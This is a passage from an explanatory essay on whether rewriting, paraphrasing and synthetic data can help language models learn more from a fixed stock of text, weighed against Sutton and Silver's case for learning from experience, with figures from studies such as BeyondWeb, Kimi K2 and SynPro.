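The evidence so far suggests that paraphrase helps in some experiments and does little in others. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*. They collected twelve computer science papers, twelve American court opinions and twelve medical case reports, all too recent for their models to have seen. For each document, they generated paraphrases and "auxiliary views", which explain the same material as a blog post, a textbook chapter, or questions and answers on a forum. They used models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and gave each model the same number of tokens about the documents whichever versions it read.

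In one test, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on six of the documents. Repeating the originals helped for about 20 exposures. The model then began to overfit, memorising the exact text at the expense of more general learning, and its scores fell sharply. With nine paraphrases of each document in rotation, it kept improving until about 40 exposures. Paraphrases slightly harmed the smallest model and helped only models with 7 billion parameters or more.

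That test used a small batch size. A batch is the text a model reads between one adjustment of its parameters and the next. In a larger batch, the documents make up a smaller share of the text, which also prevents overfitting. As the batches grew from 64 sequences to 256, repeating the original documents became almost as good as paraphrasing them for questions that required an inference. Paraphrasing's lead in simple factual recall also shrank, and at 256 sequences the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters recalled facts better from the originals.

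The difference in batch size could account for the conflicting results. Allen-Zhu and Li found a large benefit from rewording with batches of 96 sequences, while an earlier study by Chang and colleagues used batches of 2,048 and found that paraphrase made factual learning worse. Developers pretrain with large batches, so plain rewording may help them much less than the biography experiments suggest.

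Lee and colleagues continued pretraining a partly trained model with 7 billion parameters for 100 steps, using its original settings and a batch size of 1,024. When they then tested the model on multiple-choice questions, the auxiliary views kept their advantage.

| What the model read about the documents | Factual questions | Inference questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Originals | 37.2% | 42.1% |
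| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The researchers drew the factual questions from sentences in the originals, and the auxiliary views contained the answers less often. Even so, the model recalled the facts better after reading the explanations. But a model that had read only the auxiliary views was worse at completing sentences with the exact words than one that had read only the originals.

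The gains are small in absolute terms. With 322 inference questions, the difference between paraphrases and auxiliary views alone is about 30 answers. But the benefit grew with model size, and adding auxiliary views improved most of the scores of five other models. A 100-step run late in training is far from a full pretraining run, and rewriting an entire pretraining set is a different task from teaching a model 36 documents.

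GPT-4, which wrote the EntiGraph passages, is a much stronger model than the one that learned from them. *Continually self-improving AI* treats whether a model could do without a stronger teacher as a separate question. Lee and colleagues had eleven generators, which varied in model and reasoning effort, write the auxiliary views. The factual scores all fell between 38.5% and 40.5%, against 37.7% for paraphrases. Neither the generator's size nor its knowledge of the subject made a clear difference, and the one with the least knowledge produced the most useful text. It seems that the knowledge comes from the document and the generator mostly needs to re-explain it.

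### What more phrasings can't reach

Yang and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of EntiGraph that implies an upper limit on what the method can achieve. It treats the documents as a network in which some entities are directly linked, and the trained model has at first memorised only those links. At each step, EntiGraph picks two entities at random. If a chain of links leads from the first to the second, EntiGraph writes out the connection and the trained model memorises it; otherwise, nothing happens.

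Accuracy rises quickly at first, then more slowly as most of the easy connections are already there, and finally stops. With a large number of entities and an average of λ links leading out of each one, the share of pairs that EntiGraph can ever connect is approximately:

C = (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1))

Here ρ is the chance that the chains starting from an entity soon die out. The factor 1 − ρ appears twice because the chains leading out of the first entity and those leading into the second both have to keep going. With two links per entity, ρ is about 0.20 and C is about 0.63, so EntiGraph would never connect about 37% of the pairs, however much text it produced. Three links per entity would raise C to about 0.88, but that would take documents that contain more information.

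This ceiling still overstates what is known, because the mathematical model counts any pair connected by a chain as known, even if the chain gives only a hypothesis, as it did with fish oil and Raynaud's.

A shortage of phrasings is a good explanation for why a model can't use a melting point that a chemist entered in only one table. A developer could improve the model's chance of learning the figure by rewriting the table as a textbook passage, a set of questions and a comparison with similar compounds. If the chemist never measured the melting point, rewriting the table can't supply it.

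## The case that a learner must act in the world

If nobody has measured a compound's melting point, a chemist has to heat the compound and watch. Some researchers think AI systems will have to learn most of what they don't yet know in the same way, by acting and observing the results. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue this for AI in general in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for founding reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error. David Silver, his former student, worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go grandmaster in 2016.

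They use "experience" to mean data that an agent (a program that takes actions) generates by interacting with its environment. Sutton traces the idea to a talk Alan Turing gave in 1947, according to the NUS News article *Experience beats knowledge*.

### The argument in steps

Silver and Sutton don't number their premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human writing doesn't contain everything worth knowing. New theorems, technologies and scientific findings lie outside it.
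2. In mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used most of the writing that could improve a strong model, or soon will have.
3. To keep improving, models therefore need a new source of data, which must stay useful as they get better.
4. A fixed procedure for generating synthetic data doesn't stay useful, because a strong enough model outgrows it.
5. An agent that acts in an environment keeps getting new data. As it improves, it reaches situations it couldn't reach before and observes what happens there.
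6. So further progress has to come mainly from experience.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second, that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", is weaker because Silver and Sutton cite no measurement of it. Epoch's index of AI capabilities rose at about the same rate after their essay as before it, though that doesn't refute them, because developers were also using reinforcement learning.

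The fourth premise depends on the word "fixed". AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned by playing against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did. It discovered new strategies in chess and Go entirely on a computer. Silver and Sutton count this as experience, but it took place in a simulation whose rules exactly matched the real game's. They acknowledge that such methods didn't carry over from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended real-world problems.

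Silver and Sutton also object to how people usually judge a model's output. If a model proposes a cake recipe, an expert can read it and decide whether it looks good, or someone can bake the cake and report how it tastes. If experts judge only by reading, the model can't learn that a strange-looking recipe makes an excellent cake, which limits how well it can perform. They call the report on the taste a grounded reward because it measures what happened after the action, though a person may still supply it.

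Without such signals, they argue, an AI system becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". A model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments and revising their ideas.

But the person who draws the conclusion need not be the one who ran the experiment. Michelson and Morley published measurements in 1887 that fitted badly with the physics of the time, and Einstein published a theory that accounted for them 18 years later. The history therefore shows only that somebody has to act in the world, not necessarily the learner. A model could work from published results, although it would have to wait for people to produce them.

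### A world larger than the learner

Sutton developed a second argument, the "big world hypothesis", with Khurram Javed, then his PhD student at the University of Alberta. According to this hypothesis, the world in many problems is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which could not represent the best way to act even with infinite data. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023) summarises an early talk on the idea, which Javed and Sutton published as a short paper, *The Big World Hypothesis*, in 2024.

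The main reason to believe it is that the world contains other agents. Two equally complex systems can't hold complete models of each other, let alone of everything else. An agent therefore has to approximate, and it does best if its approximation suits the part of the world it is currently in.

A toy example shows why this favours continued learning. Suppose the daily temperature in a town follows a smooth yearly cycle between 0 °C and 20 °C, and a forecaster can remember only one number. The best fixed guess is 10 °C, which is off by 6.4 °C on average. A century of records wouldn't improve that guess. A forecaster who updates the number each day to the latest temperature is off by only about 0.1 °C.

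A forecaster with more memory could learn the whole yearly curve and then stop learning. The big world hypothesis implies that for many real problems, no agent will ever have enough memory to do the equivalent. In *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues try to make this precise by treating the agent as a small program running inside a larger one, its environment. The environment has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent grows. The researchers prove that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could.

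"Worse" here is relative to a goal called interactivity, which measures how well an agent keeps adapting its behaviour by learning new predictions. Unsurprisingly, an agent needs to keep learning to score well on this measure. But an agent that only has to play noughts and crosses can learn the game once and stop. The proof therefore doesn't show how many useful tasks resemble the forecaster's.

The hypothesis is also more about an agent's size than about running out of text. If an agent would fall short even with infinite data, its size is the cause, and more text or experience would not fix that.

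### "A big mistake"

In August 2026, Sutton and Javed discussed synthetic data on a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, which published the transcript as *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Co-host Sonya Huang asked whether generating such data was a general method that uses computing power. Sutton said, "That's just a big mistake."

Her question referred to *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton's 2019 essay. According to The Decoder's article *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, the essay's central claim is that the biggest advances have come from machines that learn with a lot of computing and little built-in human knowledge. Sutton thinks synthetic data puts the human knowledge back in.

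Sutton and Javed have a commercial interest in the answer because they founded Oak Lab, a company building agents that learn continually from their own experience. Sutton mentioned during the recording that he had talked to the hosts that day about investing. Sequoia also backs Silver's new company, according to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix…*. Javed expects results to get worse before they get better, so Oak Lab's first systems may not be good evidence of whether he is right.

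The interview runs together four claims, any of which could be true without the others:

- The world contains more than any record or simulation of it.
- People have to decide which synthetic data is good, so human expertise remains the bottleneck.
- A simulated world is wrong in ways that matter.
- A system whose weights (another name for its parameters) stay fixed after training can't keep up.

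The claim about size is almost certainly true, but it doesn't show that synthetic data is a mistake. Omissions matter only if they affect the task. A road map leaves out nearly everything about the land, and drivers can still use it to get home.

### The drone that navigates by echo

To show why human expertise is the bottleneck, Javed asks how one would train a drone to fly by echolocation, like a bat. The drone makes a click and listens for the echo. If the echo returns after t seconds, the distance to the wall is:

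d = vt/2

Here v is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second at 20 °C. We divide by two because the sound travels to the wall and back. An echo after 11.7 milliseconds means the wall is 2 metres away.

To train the drone on synthetic data, somebody has to write a program that turns the layout of a room into echoes. The programmer needs to know that curtains absorb sound, that corners return several overlapping echoes, and that the drone's own rotors are loud. The program can then generate a billion flights, but none of them will include rotor noise if the programmer forgot it. Javed says that even data covering 50 different universes wouldn't help until people had worked out the problem. A drone learning from experience would click, move and detect whether it had hit something, so nobody would have to tell it how curtains affect sound.

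The same example shows how a simulation can be wrong. Suppose the program always sets the speed of sound to 343 metres per second, and the drone flies in a cold store at 0 °C, where the speed is about 331. The drone will overestimate the distance to a wall 2 metres away by about 7 centimetres. That error is harmless in a warehouse aisle but may not be in a doorway. An engineer could fix it by varying the temperature in the simulation, but only after realising that temperature matters.

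Learning from experience still requires experts. Somebody has to build the drone, choose its microphones, decide what counts as a successful flight and pay for the crashes. Silver and Sutton accept that people would still set the goals. In one of their examples, a user asks for help getting fitter, and the system combines heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward. This still takes some human work per task, though less than writing a simulator.

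Synthetic text may also need less expertise than a synthetic room. Huang suggested that a developer could train on two datasets, compare the loss curves, and keep whichever dataset gave the better model. Javed replied that people still have to think of the datasets, and asked who would generate them if all the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic went on vacation. This reply describes how the companies work now, but it doesn't show that a model couldn't take over the job. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the model needs little expertise of its own, at least for re-explaining existing documents.

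### Driving in simulation

Huang then brought up self-driving cars. Her understanding was that many of the newest companies had trained mainly in simulation, then done some further training for real roads, and that this had worked very well. She didn't name any companies or give figures.

Javed didn't dispute that it worked. He asked how many engineers had built the simulation, and guessed that they had repeatedly trained a car in it, found that the car drove badly on real roads, and corrected the simulation. The engineers were learning from the world on the car's behalf. He would rather the agent did this itself, by building a model from experience and correcting it whenever a prediction failed. Sutton added that something unexpected will happen anyway when the car drives on real roads.

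This answer is good on cost but weaker on error. If engineers can correct a simulation until cars drive well, its remaining mistakes don't matter much for driving. Driving is worth the expense because one simulator can serve millions of cars, but few people would pay a team of engineers to simulate how a single small warehouse operates. Javed's objection applies best to the many tasks that are too small or too particular to simulate, and it seems right about those.

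Simulations may also improve until people no longer have to correct them. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, which holds that different models, as they improve, come to represent the world in the same way. If that is right, models that generate training worlds may converge on the processes that produce the real world. An agent trained in those simulated worlds should then work in reality without further practice. The big world hypothesis describes most real problems today, but how long it will continue to do so is much less certain.

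Of Sutton's examples, other people are the hardest to simulate. "There's no way we can have synthetic data for other people's minds," he said. Taken literally, this is too strong, since a language model can write a plausible reply from an imaginary customer. But to learn what a particular customer wants, somebody has to ask her or watch what she buys.

The objection is weakest in mathematics and code, as The Next Web points out, because a program can check the answers. Sutton made a similar distinction in *Richard Sutton*, an earlier interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that mathematics is a matter of working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned". On that view, a computer could in principle work out many implied facts by itself, but it would need to act in the world to learn absent ones.

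### Weights that stop changing

A typical language model's weights don't change after training, however many people use it. Sutton finds it absurd to call something an expert when it no longer learns. A new employee becomes useful by learning what the clients like and how the company works, and nobody could have put all of that into a training set beforehand.

Patel replied that models can adapt within a conversation. A model working on a mathematics problem may detect that its approach is failing and start again. A company can also let a model search the company's files. But the model keeps nothing from a conversation unless someone stores it and gives it back to the model.

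Changing a model's weights after every conversation is difficult because updating the whole model on one new example tends to damage what it already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Javed gives the coding company Cursor as a partial exception. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from many users and makes one update from the whole batch. That limits the damage, but it doesn't let one user teach the model something specific.

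Sutton calls the problem "totally curable". His cure has two parts:

1. Each weight gets its own step size, which sets how far a new example can move it. Most are tiny, so most of the network stays as it was.
2. The training method keeps adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training starts with a lot of random variety and gradually uses it up.

He hopes to combine the two well within a couple of years. Lewandowski and colleagues found that standard deep networks struggled to keep adapting in their own test, which suggests the problem is real but doesn't show whether this solution will work.

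Learning continually and learning by acting are separate. Fixed weights limit when a model can learn but have little bearing on which data it needs. A developer could update a model every night on the day's newspapers without the model ever acting, and a laboratory robot could run ten thousand experiments and then train once on the results.

### Learning by watching

Yann LeCun, who compared what a four-year-old sees with the text a language model reads, also thinks text is too narrow a source. But he emphasizes action less than Sutton does. His 2022 position paper, *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence*, proposes a system that learns largely by observation. It would build a world model, a component that predicts what will happen next, and use it to compare possible actions before taking one.

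The world model would predict a summary of what happens next in a video, rather than every pixel. On a road lined with trees, the summary would include, for example, the positions of the other cars, but not the flutter of each leaf, which nobody can predict and a driver doesn't need to. LeCun also co-authored *LeWorldModel* (2026), which is about learning this sort of model directly from pixels. *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models* (2026) cites both that paper and his earlier one.

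If LeCun is right, a shortage of text would not immediately force developers to send robots into the world, because a lot of video already exists. But a learner that only watches often can't tell causes from coincidences. Someone who watched people with Raynaud's syndrome buy fish oil and get better couldn't tell whether the oil had helped or whether healthier people were more likely to buy it. Researchers could tell from the trial, because the patients didn't choose which capsules they got.

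Sutton and Javed also want world models that an agent learns from its own actions. Sutton told Huang that nobody in the field had yet learned a model and then planned with it. This is odd, because his essay with Silver cites a paper on mastering Atari games, Go, chess and shogi "by planning with a learned model". Javed's narrower version of the claim covers only models built from abstractions that the system discovers for itself, and is easier to defend.

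### Text as the starting point

Patel's main reply to Sutton is that a model trained on text can be the base for learning from experience. He agrees that most computing will eventually go into learning from experience. But trial and error needs some successes to learn from, and imitating people gives a model a reasonable chance of getting an answer right.

A rough calculation shows how much this helps. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts needs about a hundred attempts, on average, to get its first success. A model that chose ten tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce one particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts, so in practice it would never get a reward to learn from.

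Sutton argued that a language model can't supply prior knowledge, because prior knowledge has to be knowledge of something, and the model has no goal and no way to find out whether what it said was right. In his view, it predicts what a person would say, not what the world will do in response. This seems too strict. A model that predicts the digits after "gallium melts at" is predicting a fact about the world, even if its evidence is second-hand. The model also has a goal in Sutton's sense once a developer gives it problems with checkable answers.

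He also argued from history that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and added scalable learning later, but in practice they became attached to the knowledge and lost to people who hadn't. He admitted he was speculating about the reason. AlphaZero supports his argument, because it used no human games and was stronger than AlphaGo. AlphaProof fits it less well. Silver and Sutton offer it as an early success of learning from experience, but it started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians before it generated a hundred million more.

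By August 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. "We can do as much pre-training as we want," Javed told Sequoia Capital, but he objected that learning stops afterward. He doubts that developers could apply his and Sutton's algorithms to an existing model. He thinks they would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it learned how to keep learning while it learned facts. If he is right, today's models are a poor starting point for learning from experience, though today's text could still be good material for training new ones.

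### What the argument leaves open

Someone could accept all four of Sutton and Javed's claims and still think that models have learned only part of what people have written. We can't infer how well a model has learned the chemist's table from the size of the world or the errors of simulators.

Silver and Sutton say that developers have consumed most of the best data, or soon will have. But consuming a text in this sense only means training on it, and Allen-Zhu and Li showed with biographies that a model can train on a text many times without being able to use the facts in it.

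Gaining experience can also be slow. Silver and Sutton note that a new drug needs real-world trials, which take time, and they think this may limit how fast AI improves itself. The longer a result takes, the more reason developers have to get what they can from existing text while they wait.

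## Whether rewriting helps when the source knowledge is held fixed

To find out how much more a model can learn from existing text, researchers keep the source documents the same and change only their form. Ideally, they train three models of equal size on equal amounts of text. The first trains on the source documents repeatedly, the second on those documents plus rewritten versions of them, and the third on new documents. If the second model outperforms the first, the source documents contained something the first model failed to learn through repetition. The third model's performance shows how much a larger supply of text would have helped.

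Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, express the result as a recovery ratio:

recovery = (rewritten − repeated) / (new − repeated)

If the three models score 50% with repeats, 53% with rewriting and 56% with new documents, rewriting recovers half of the gain from new documents. A recovery above 100% would be surprising, because new documents contain facts that a faithful rewrite of the old ones can't supply.

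Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works nearly as well as training on fresh text, and that returns diminish rapidly after around forty passes. A test with only two passes therefore leaves little room for new documents to improve the results.

### Rewriting a page or writing a new one

A model can generate training text from scratch, using what it has already learned, instead of rewriting an existing document. Cosmopedia, for example, contains over 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories that the model Mixtral wrote from prompts about chosen topics. A small model trained on Cosmopedia may pick up facts from Mixtral that were missing from the small model's own source documents, so this method can't show how much more a model could learn from those documents.

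*Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, 2024) proposed a pretraining method called WRAP, in which an off-the-shelf chat model paraphrases web pages in a chosen style, such as that of Wikipedia or a list of questions and answers. A new model then trains on both the pages and the paraphrases. On C4, a noisy collection of web pages, this made pretraining about three times faster. Maini attributed the gain partly to better writing and partly to styles that resemble the tests, so the model may have mainly learned what test questions look like.

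*Recycling the Web* (2025) describes REWIRE, a variant meant to rescue pages that developers would otherwise discard. The idea is that many of these pages contain useful knowledge but are too incoherent or thin to learn from. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters identifies a page's purpose and the steps needed to achieve it, then writes an improved version. A filter picks the best results using examples of good text, including synthetic instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. REWIRE may well increase the supply of usable text, but it is a poor test of what form alone contributes because it brings in a large model's knowledge and favours explanatory text.

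### Ten billion tokens in different forms

In August 2025, DatologyAI tested the effect of form more directly in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, which introduced a rewriting method called BeyondWeb. Maini was one of the paper's two core researchers. The team trained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 14 tests.

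| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens of web text, two passes | 45.5% |
| 20 billion tokens of web text, one pass | 46.2% |
| 10 billion tokens and a model's continuations of them | 46.2% |
| 10 billion tokens and rewritten copies of the same pages | 49.2% |
| BeyondWeb | 50.4% |

DatologyAI emphasises the 50.4% and says that BeyondWeb breaks through the data wall, but it isn't clear that this run used the same source pages as the others. In the paper's general description of the experiments, every method rewrites the same 10 billion tokens unless a test requires otherwise. Elsewhere in the paper, BeyondWeb starts from a different, carefully selected set of web pages. The 49.2% is easier to interpret because DatologyAI states that the rewritten copies behind it came from pages already in the training mix.

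Rewriting added 3.7 points, while doubling the amount of web text added 0.7, so even the cleaner figure gives a recovery ratio of over 500%. Doubling the web text helped little partly because two passes over the same text do little harm, and partly because the extra text wasn't very new. The researchers had split paragraphs in the middle, so the full dataset mostly supplied the missing halves. Making up for a shortage of web text therefore can't explain all of the 3.7-point gain. Rewriting must have added something that web pages lack, such as clearer explanations, a closer match to the tests, or knowledge from the rewriting model.

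The last problem clearly applies to the continuations. DatologyAI acknowledges that the model that wrote them, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, had trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and might have added knowledge from that training.

The team also tried rewriting low-quality pages. A mix of good pages and untouched low-quality ones scored 45.6%, and rewriting the low-quality half raised this to 48.6%. That was still slightly below the 49.2% from rewriting the good pages, even though the low-quality pages contained facts that the good ones didn't. The new facts may have added little to the score because the tests mostly cover school science, common sense and reading comprehension rather than obscure facts such as rare melting points.

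In another experiment, DatologyAI asked a model to summarise pages without further guidance on style. Training on the summaries worked about as well as training on Cosmopedia, a set of textbooks that a larger model wrote from scratch. The scores were 46.7% and 47.1%, though a figure caption in the same paper gives 46.8% for both. DatologyAI concludes that synthetic text helps partly because it packs more information into each token.

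This is fairly good evidence that form matters, since the summaries left out facts and still beat repetition by about 1.2 points. But summaries are shorter than their source pages, so filling 10 billion tokens with them would take extra pages, several summaries of each page, or repeated passes. The paper doesn't specify which of these the team used.

### Ten passes or ten versions

Moonshot AI tested the effect of rewriting on factual knowledge more directly for its model *Kimi K2* (2025), which has a trillion parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. To decide how to use its best factual text, the company compared ten passes through the raw text, ten passes through one rewritten version, and one pass through each of ten rewritten versions. It tested what the models had learned with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI.

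One pass through ten rewritten versions of a text beat ten passes through a single version, according to a DigitalOcean tutorial. The model trains on each passage ten times in every case, so if one rewritten version does better than the raw text, the rewriter has improved the passage, and any further gain from using ten versions comes from the differences among them.

The blog post *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025) explains that a model that has memorised an encyclopedia article through repetition may recite it when asked a specific question, instead of answering. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's results with invented biographies.

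To help keep the source knowledge fixed, Moonshot rewrote long documents in segments, so that details wouldn't drop out, and checked that each segment still meant the same as the original. This check should catch an invented paragraph, but it could easily miss a small change such as a corrected date.

### A model that writes its own training text

The surest way to keep out a rewriter's knowledge is to use a rewriter that has trained only on the source documents. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, came close to doing this. Zitong Yang had also led the work on EntiGraph, which relied on GPT-4 to write its passages. The new method uses no stronger model as a writer:

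1. Train a model on the documents in the usual way.
2. Find pairs of similar documents in the collection, such as a scientific paper and a program that implements its idea.
3. Train the model further, so that when given one document of a pair it writes the other.
4. Give it documents from the collection and have it write new, related ones.
5. Train a fresh model on the original documents and the new ones together.

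Ordinary pretraining maximises the sum of log p(d) over all documents d, which treats each document as unrelated to the rest. The third step instead maximises the sum of log p(d₂ given d₁) over the pairs. Yang and colleagues suggest that this teaches the model something extra. If two documents share an underlying concept c, and depend on each other only through it, then:

p(d₂ given d₁) = Σ p(d₂ given c) × p(c given d₁)

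The sum runs over all possible concepts. To predict the second document, the model has to infer the subject of the first and then what else someone might write about it. The researchers offer this as one possible explanation of their results.

One test used a model with 3 billion parameters. Training it on 10 billion tokens repeated twenty times gave an average score of 47.7% on six sets of questions. Replacing some of the repeats with 75 billion tokens of the model's own writing raised the score to 50.0%, while training on 200 billion distinct tokens gave 53.2%. The method therefore recovered 42% of the gain from using distinct tokens instead of repeats. In a larger run, with 50 billion source tokens and a trillion tokens of training, it recovered nearly half the gain.

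That second figure is less certain, because the model that was supposed to have unlimited new text had only 482 billion distinct tokens and was trained on them about twice. In a smaller test, training twice on 200 billion tokens worked about as well as training once on 400 billion, which suggests the repetition made little difference.

TriviaQA, one of the six sets, tests factual recall. In the smaller run, accuracy was 22.5% with repetition, 25.9% with the synthetic documents and 29.9% with new text. Some of the facts were probably already in the source documents, but the model couldn't use them after twenty passes.

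The model's versions were much looser than paraphrases. In one source, a post about San Diego coffeehouses, the writer liked the beans at Café Lestat but complained that the staff couldn't make a good espresso. In one of the model's versions, the café was "by far" a stand-out and its baristas were amazing. An automated check found factual errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents, compared with 1.8% of real ones. With more source text, the error rate fell to 8.7%. The scores rose despite the errors, but a model trained this way may learn false claims about particular people and places, which general tests would rarely detect.

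### Rewriting what the model hasn't learned

Yu and Xiong's 2026 method, SynPro, is stricter about errors and also adapts as training goes on. It uses two kinds of rewriting. Rephrasing changes the wording of a document, while reformatting turns it into something like a question and answer, a comparison or a worked line of reasoning. The rewriter is a small model with 1 billion parameters, which learns by trial and error from a score for each text it produces:

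reward = quality + faithfulness + 3 × influence

One outside model judges the quality of the writing, and others help judge whether it is faithful to the source. The influence term estimates how much the text would help the model being trained at its current stage. When the model being trained stops improving, Yu and Xiong update the rewriter, produce another set of versions, add them to the earlier ones and continue. The process took three rounds.

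Before the small model was trained with the faithfulness score, only 34.8% of its reformatted texts had a relevant question and a correct answer that the source supported. Afterwards, 96.1% did. This casts doubt on any experiment that assumes a model will stick to its source when it rewrites a page.

Yu and Xiong gave each model a tenth of the optimal amount of text for its size. The largest model, with 2 billion parameters, had 4 billion tokens. It averaged 54.5% on nine tests when trained on repeats of that text until it stopped improving, 58.6% with SynPro, and 57.8% with the same amount of training on entirely new text. SynPro's gain over repetition was therefore 124% of the gain from new text. This recovery ratio was 106% for a model about half the size and 79% for one with 400 million parameters.

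Rewriting also takes computing power that a developer could spend on more training. *RePro* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, accounted for this by giving a model without rewritten text the same total computing budget. That model trained for about four passes on the best 28.8 billion tokens of a 72-billion-token collection. The model with rewritten text still did better in all five categories of tests. This suggests that rewriting is worth the computing power it uses, though the two models trained on different selections of pages.

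### Whether the rewriter supplies the knowledge

A rewriter might silently correct a mistake, define a term or add a date. A model trained on the rewritten text would learn facts missing from the source documents, and researchers would wrongly attribute any resulting gains to better phrasing.

DatologyAI tested for this by changing the rewriter. Of the four models it compared, the version of OLMo it used scored lowest on general tests, but the model trained on OLMo's rewrites scored highest, at 49.9%. Training on rewrites from Phi-4, the strongest of the four, led to a score of 49.5%. The rewriter's size made some difference, with rewriters of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters leading to scores of 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2%. Lee and colleagues found a similar result when they compared generators.

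These results show that a rewriter doesn't need to know more than other rewriters, but all of them may still know far more than the model in training. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, while the new model's source text was 10 billion. Even if the rewriters are equally helpful, the new model may have learned things from them that weren't in its source text.

Yang and colleagues' experiment is the best control for knowledge added by an outside model. They used an outside model only to find similar documents, and it wrote none of the training text. In one run, Yu and Xiong took the 400-million-parameter model that had trained on the repeated documents, taught it to follow instructions, and used it in place of their usual rewriter. The recovery ratio fell only from 79% to 68%. They call this setup a closed loop, but outside models still judged the text's quality and faithfulness,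 so they could influence what the small model wrote even though they wrote none of it themselves.

Yu and Xiong also removed the faithfulness score, which allowed the rewriter to depart from its source, and the recovery ratio fell to 39%. If rewriting helped mainly by adding knowledge, this change should have helped. However, a rewriter with 1 billion parameters probably adds more invented material than real knowledge, so a larger model might give a different result.

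### Text that looks like the tests

A model can also score higher because its training text resembles the test. Most of these benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, so a page rewritten as questions and answers gives the model practice at the format as well as restating the facts.

DatologyAI estimated the effect of format using real web pages. It raised the share of conversational text, such as question forums and customer support pages, from under 4% of the training mix to half. Scores rose by only 0.9 points, a quarter of the gain from rewriting. This suggests that format isn't the whole explanation, although customer support pages resemble exam questions much less than synthetic questions and answers do.

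SynPro has a stronger pull towards the tests, and it comes from the influence term. Yu and Xiong want to know how much training on a rewritten text would improve the model on a reference set. Measuring this for every text would be slow, so they reverse the calculation:

influence = loss on the text before training on the reference set − loss on it afterwards

For a small training step, both quantities are approximately the step size multiplied by how closely the two sets of parameter changes agree, so the order hardly matters. But the reference set is FLAN, a collection of tasks with instructions and answers, so the formula gives higher scores to text that becomes easier to predict after training on such tasks. FLAN doesn't overlap with the tests, but its style is similar.

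The separate scores fit this explanation. These are the averages for the model with 2 billion parameters, using Yu and Xiong's own categories:

| Type of test | Repeated text | SynPro | New text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 47.4% | 51.4% | 49.8% |
| World knowledge | 64.7% | 70.2% | 68.4% |
| Language understanding | 53.2% | 55.5% | 57.8% |

SynPro beat new text in the first two categories, which consist mainly of questions. It recovered about half the gain on the language tests, in which a model chooses how a passage continues or which word fits a sentence.

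Experiments with the 400-million-parameter model gave similar results. Each kind of rewriting mostly helped on the test it resembled. On HellaSwag, a test of predicting how passages continue, the model scored 35.2% with repeated text. Adding only the reformatted versions didn't change the score, while adding only the rephrased versions raised it to 38.3%. On CommonsenseQA, a question-answering test, reformatting alone raised the score from 33.6% to 37.6%, while rephrasing alone raised it to only 34.2%.

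So I would discount the claim that SynPro is better than new text.

 

That comparison probably measures practice at answering questions as well as knowledge. But rewriting also improved how well Yu and Xiong's 1.1-billion-parameter model predicted ordinary text, which practice with questions is unlikely to explain. On held-out pages from the same web collection, the loss per token was 2.855 with repetition and 2.771 with SynPro, so the SynPro model gave the correct next token about 9% more probability on average. Yu and Xiong don't report the loss for a model trained on new text, so we can't calculate a recovery ratio for this result.

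Yang and colleagues use synthetic documents that imitate web pages, so they give a model little extra practice at answering questions. On one collection of ordinary web text, their method achieved about half the improvement that new documents did in the smaller run, but only a sixth in the larger one. The researchers say that such measures had levelled off by then, and the differences were tiny. Rewriting may also help less when a model starts with more text, which would matter a lot to developers who already have trillions of tokens.

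### Who ran the tests

BeyondWeb is part of the data curation platform that DatologyAI describes as its product. The paper explains BeyondWeb's strategies only in general terms, so the 50.4% figure is hard for others to check. The company's commercial interest is less of a worry for the 49.2% figure, because it comes from a simpler method and makes BeyondWeb look less exceptional.

The other two main experiments come from teams that don't sell that product. Yu and Xiong worked mainly at Carnegie Mellon University and published their code, while Yang and colleagues were at Apple and Stanford. But both teams were testing methods they had invented, so they probably put more effort into those methods than into the repetition they compared them with.

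Of these figures, Yang and colleagues' 42% is probably the best guide to how much changing the form of a text can help, because it comes from a run with a real shortage of text, a fair supply of new documents for comparison and no outside writer. A better method might recover more of the remaining 58%, but some of that gap must come from facts missing from the 10 billion source tokens.

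## Whether variety matters more than volume

A developer who has run out of new documents can train on the old ones again, or can have a model write different versions of them. The case for the versions has four steps:

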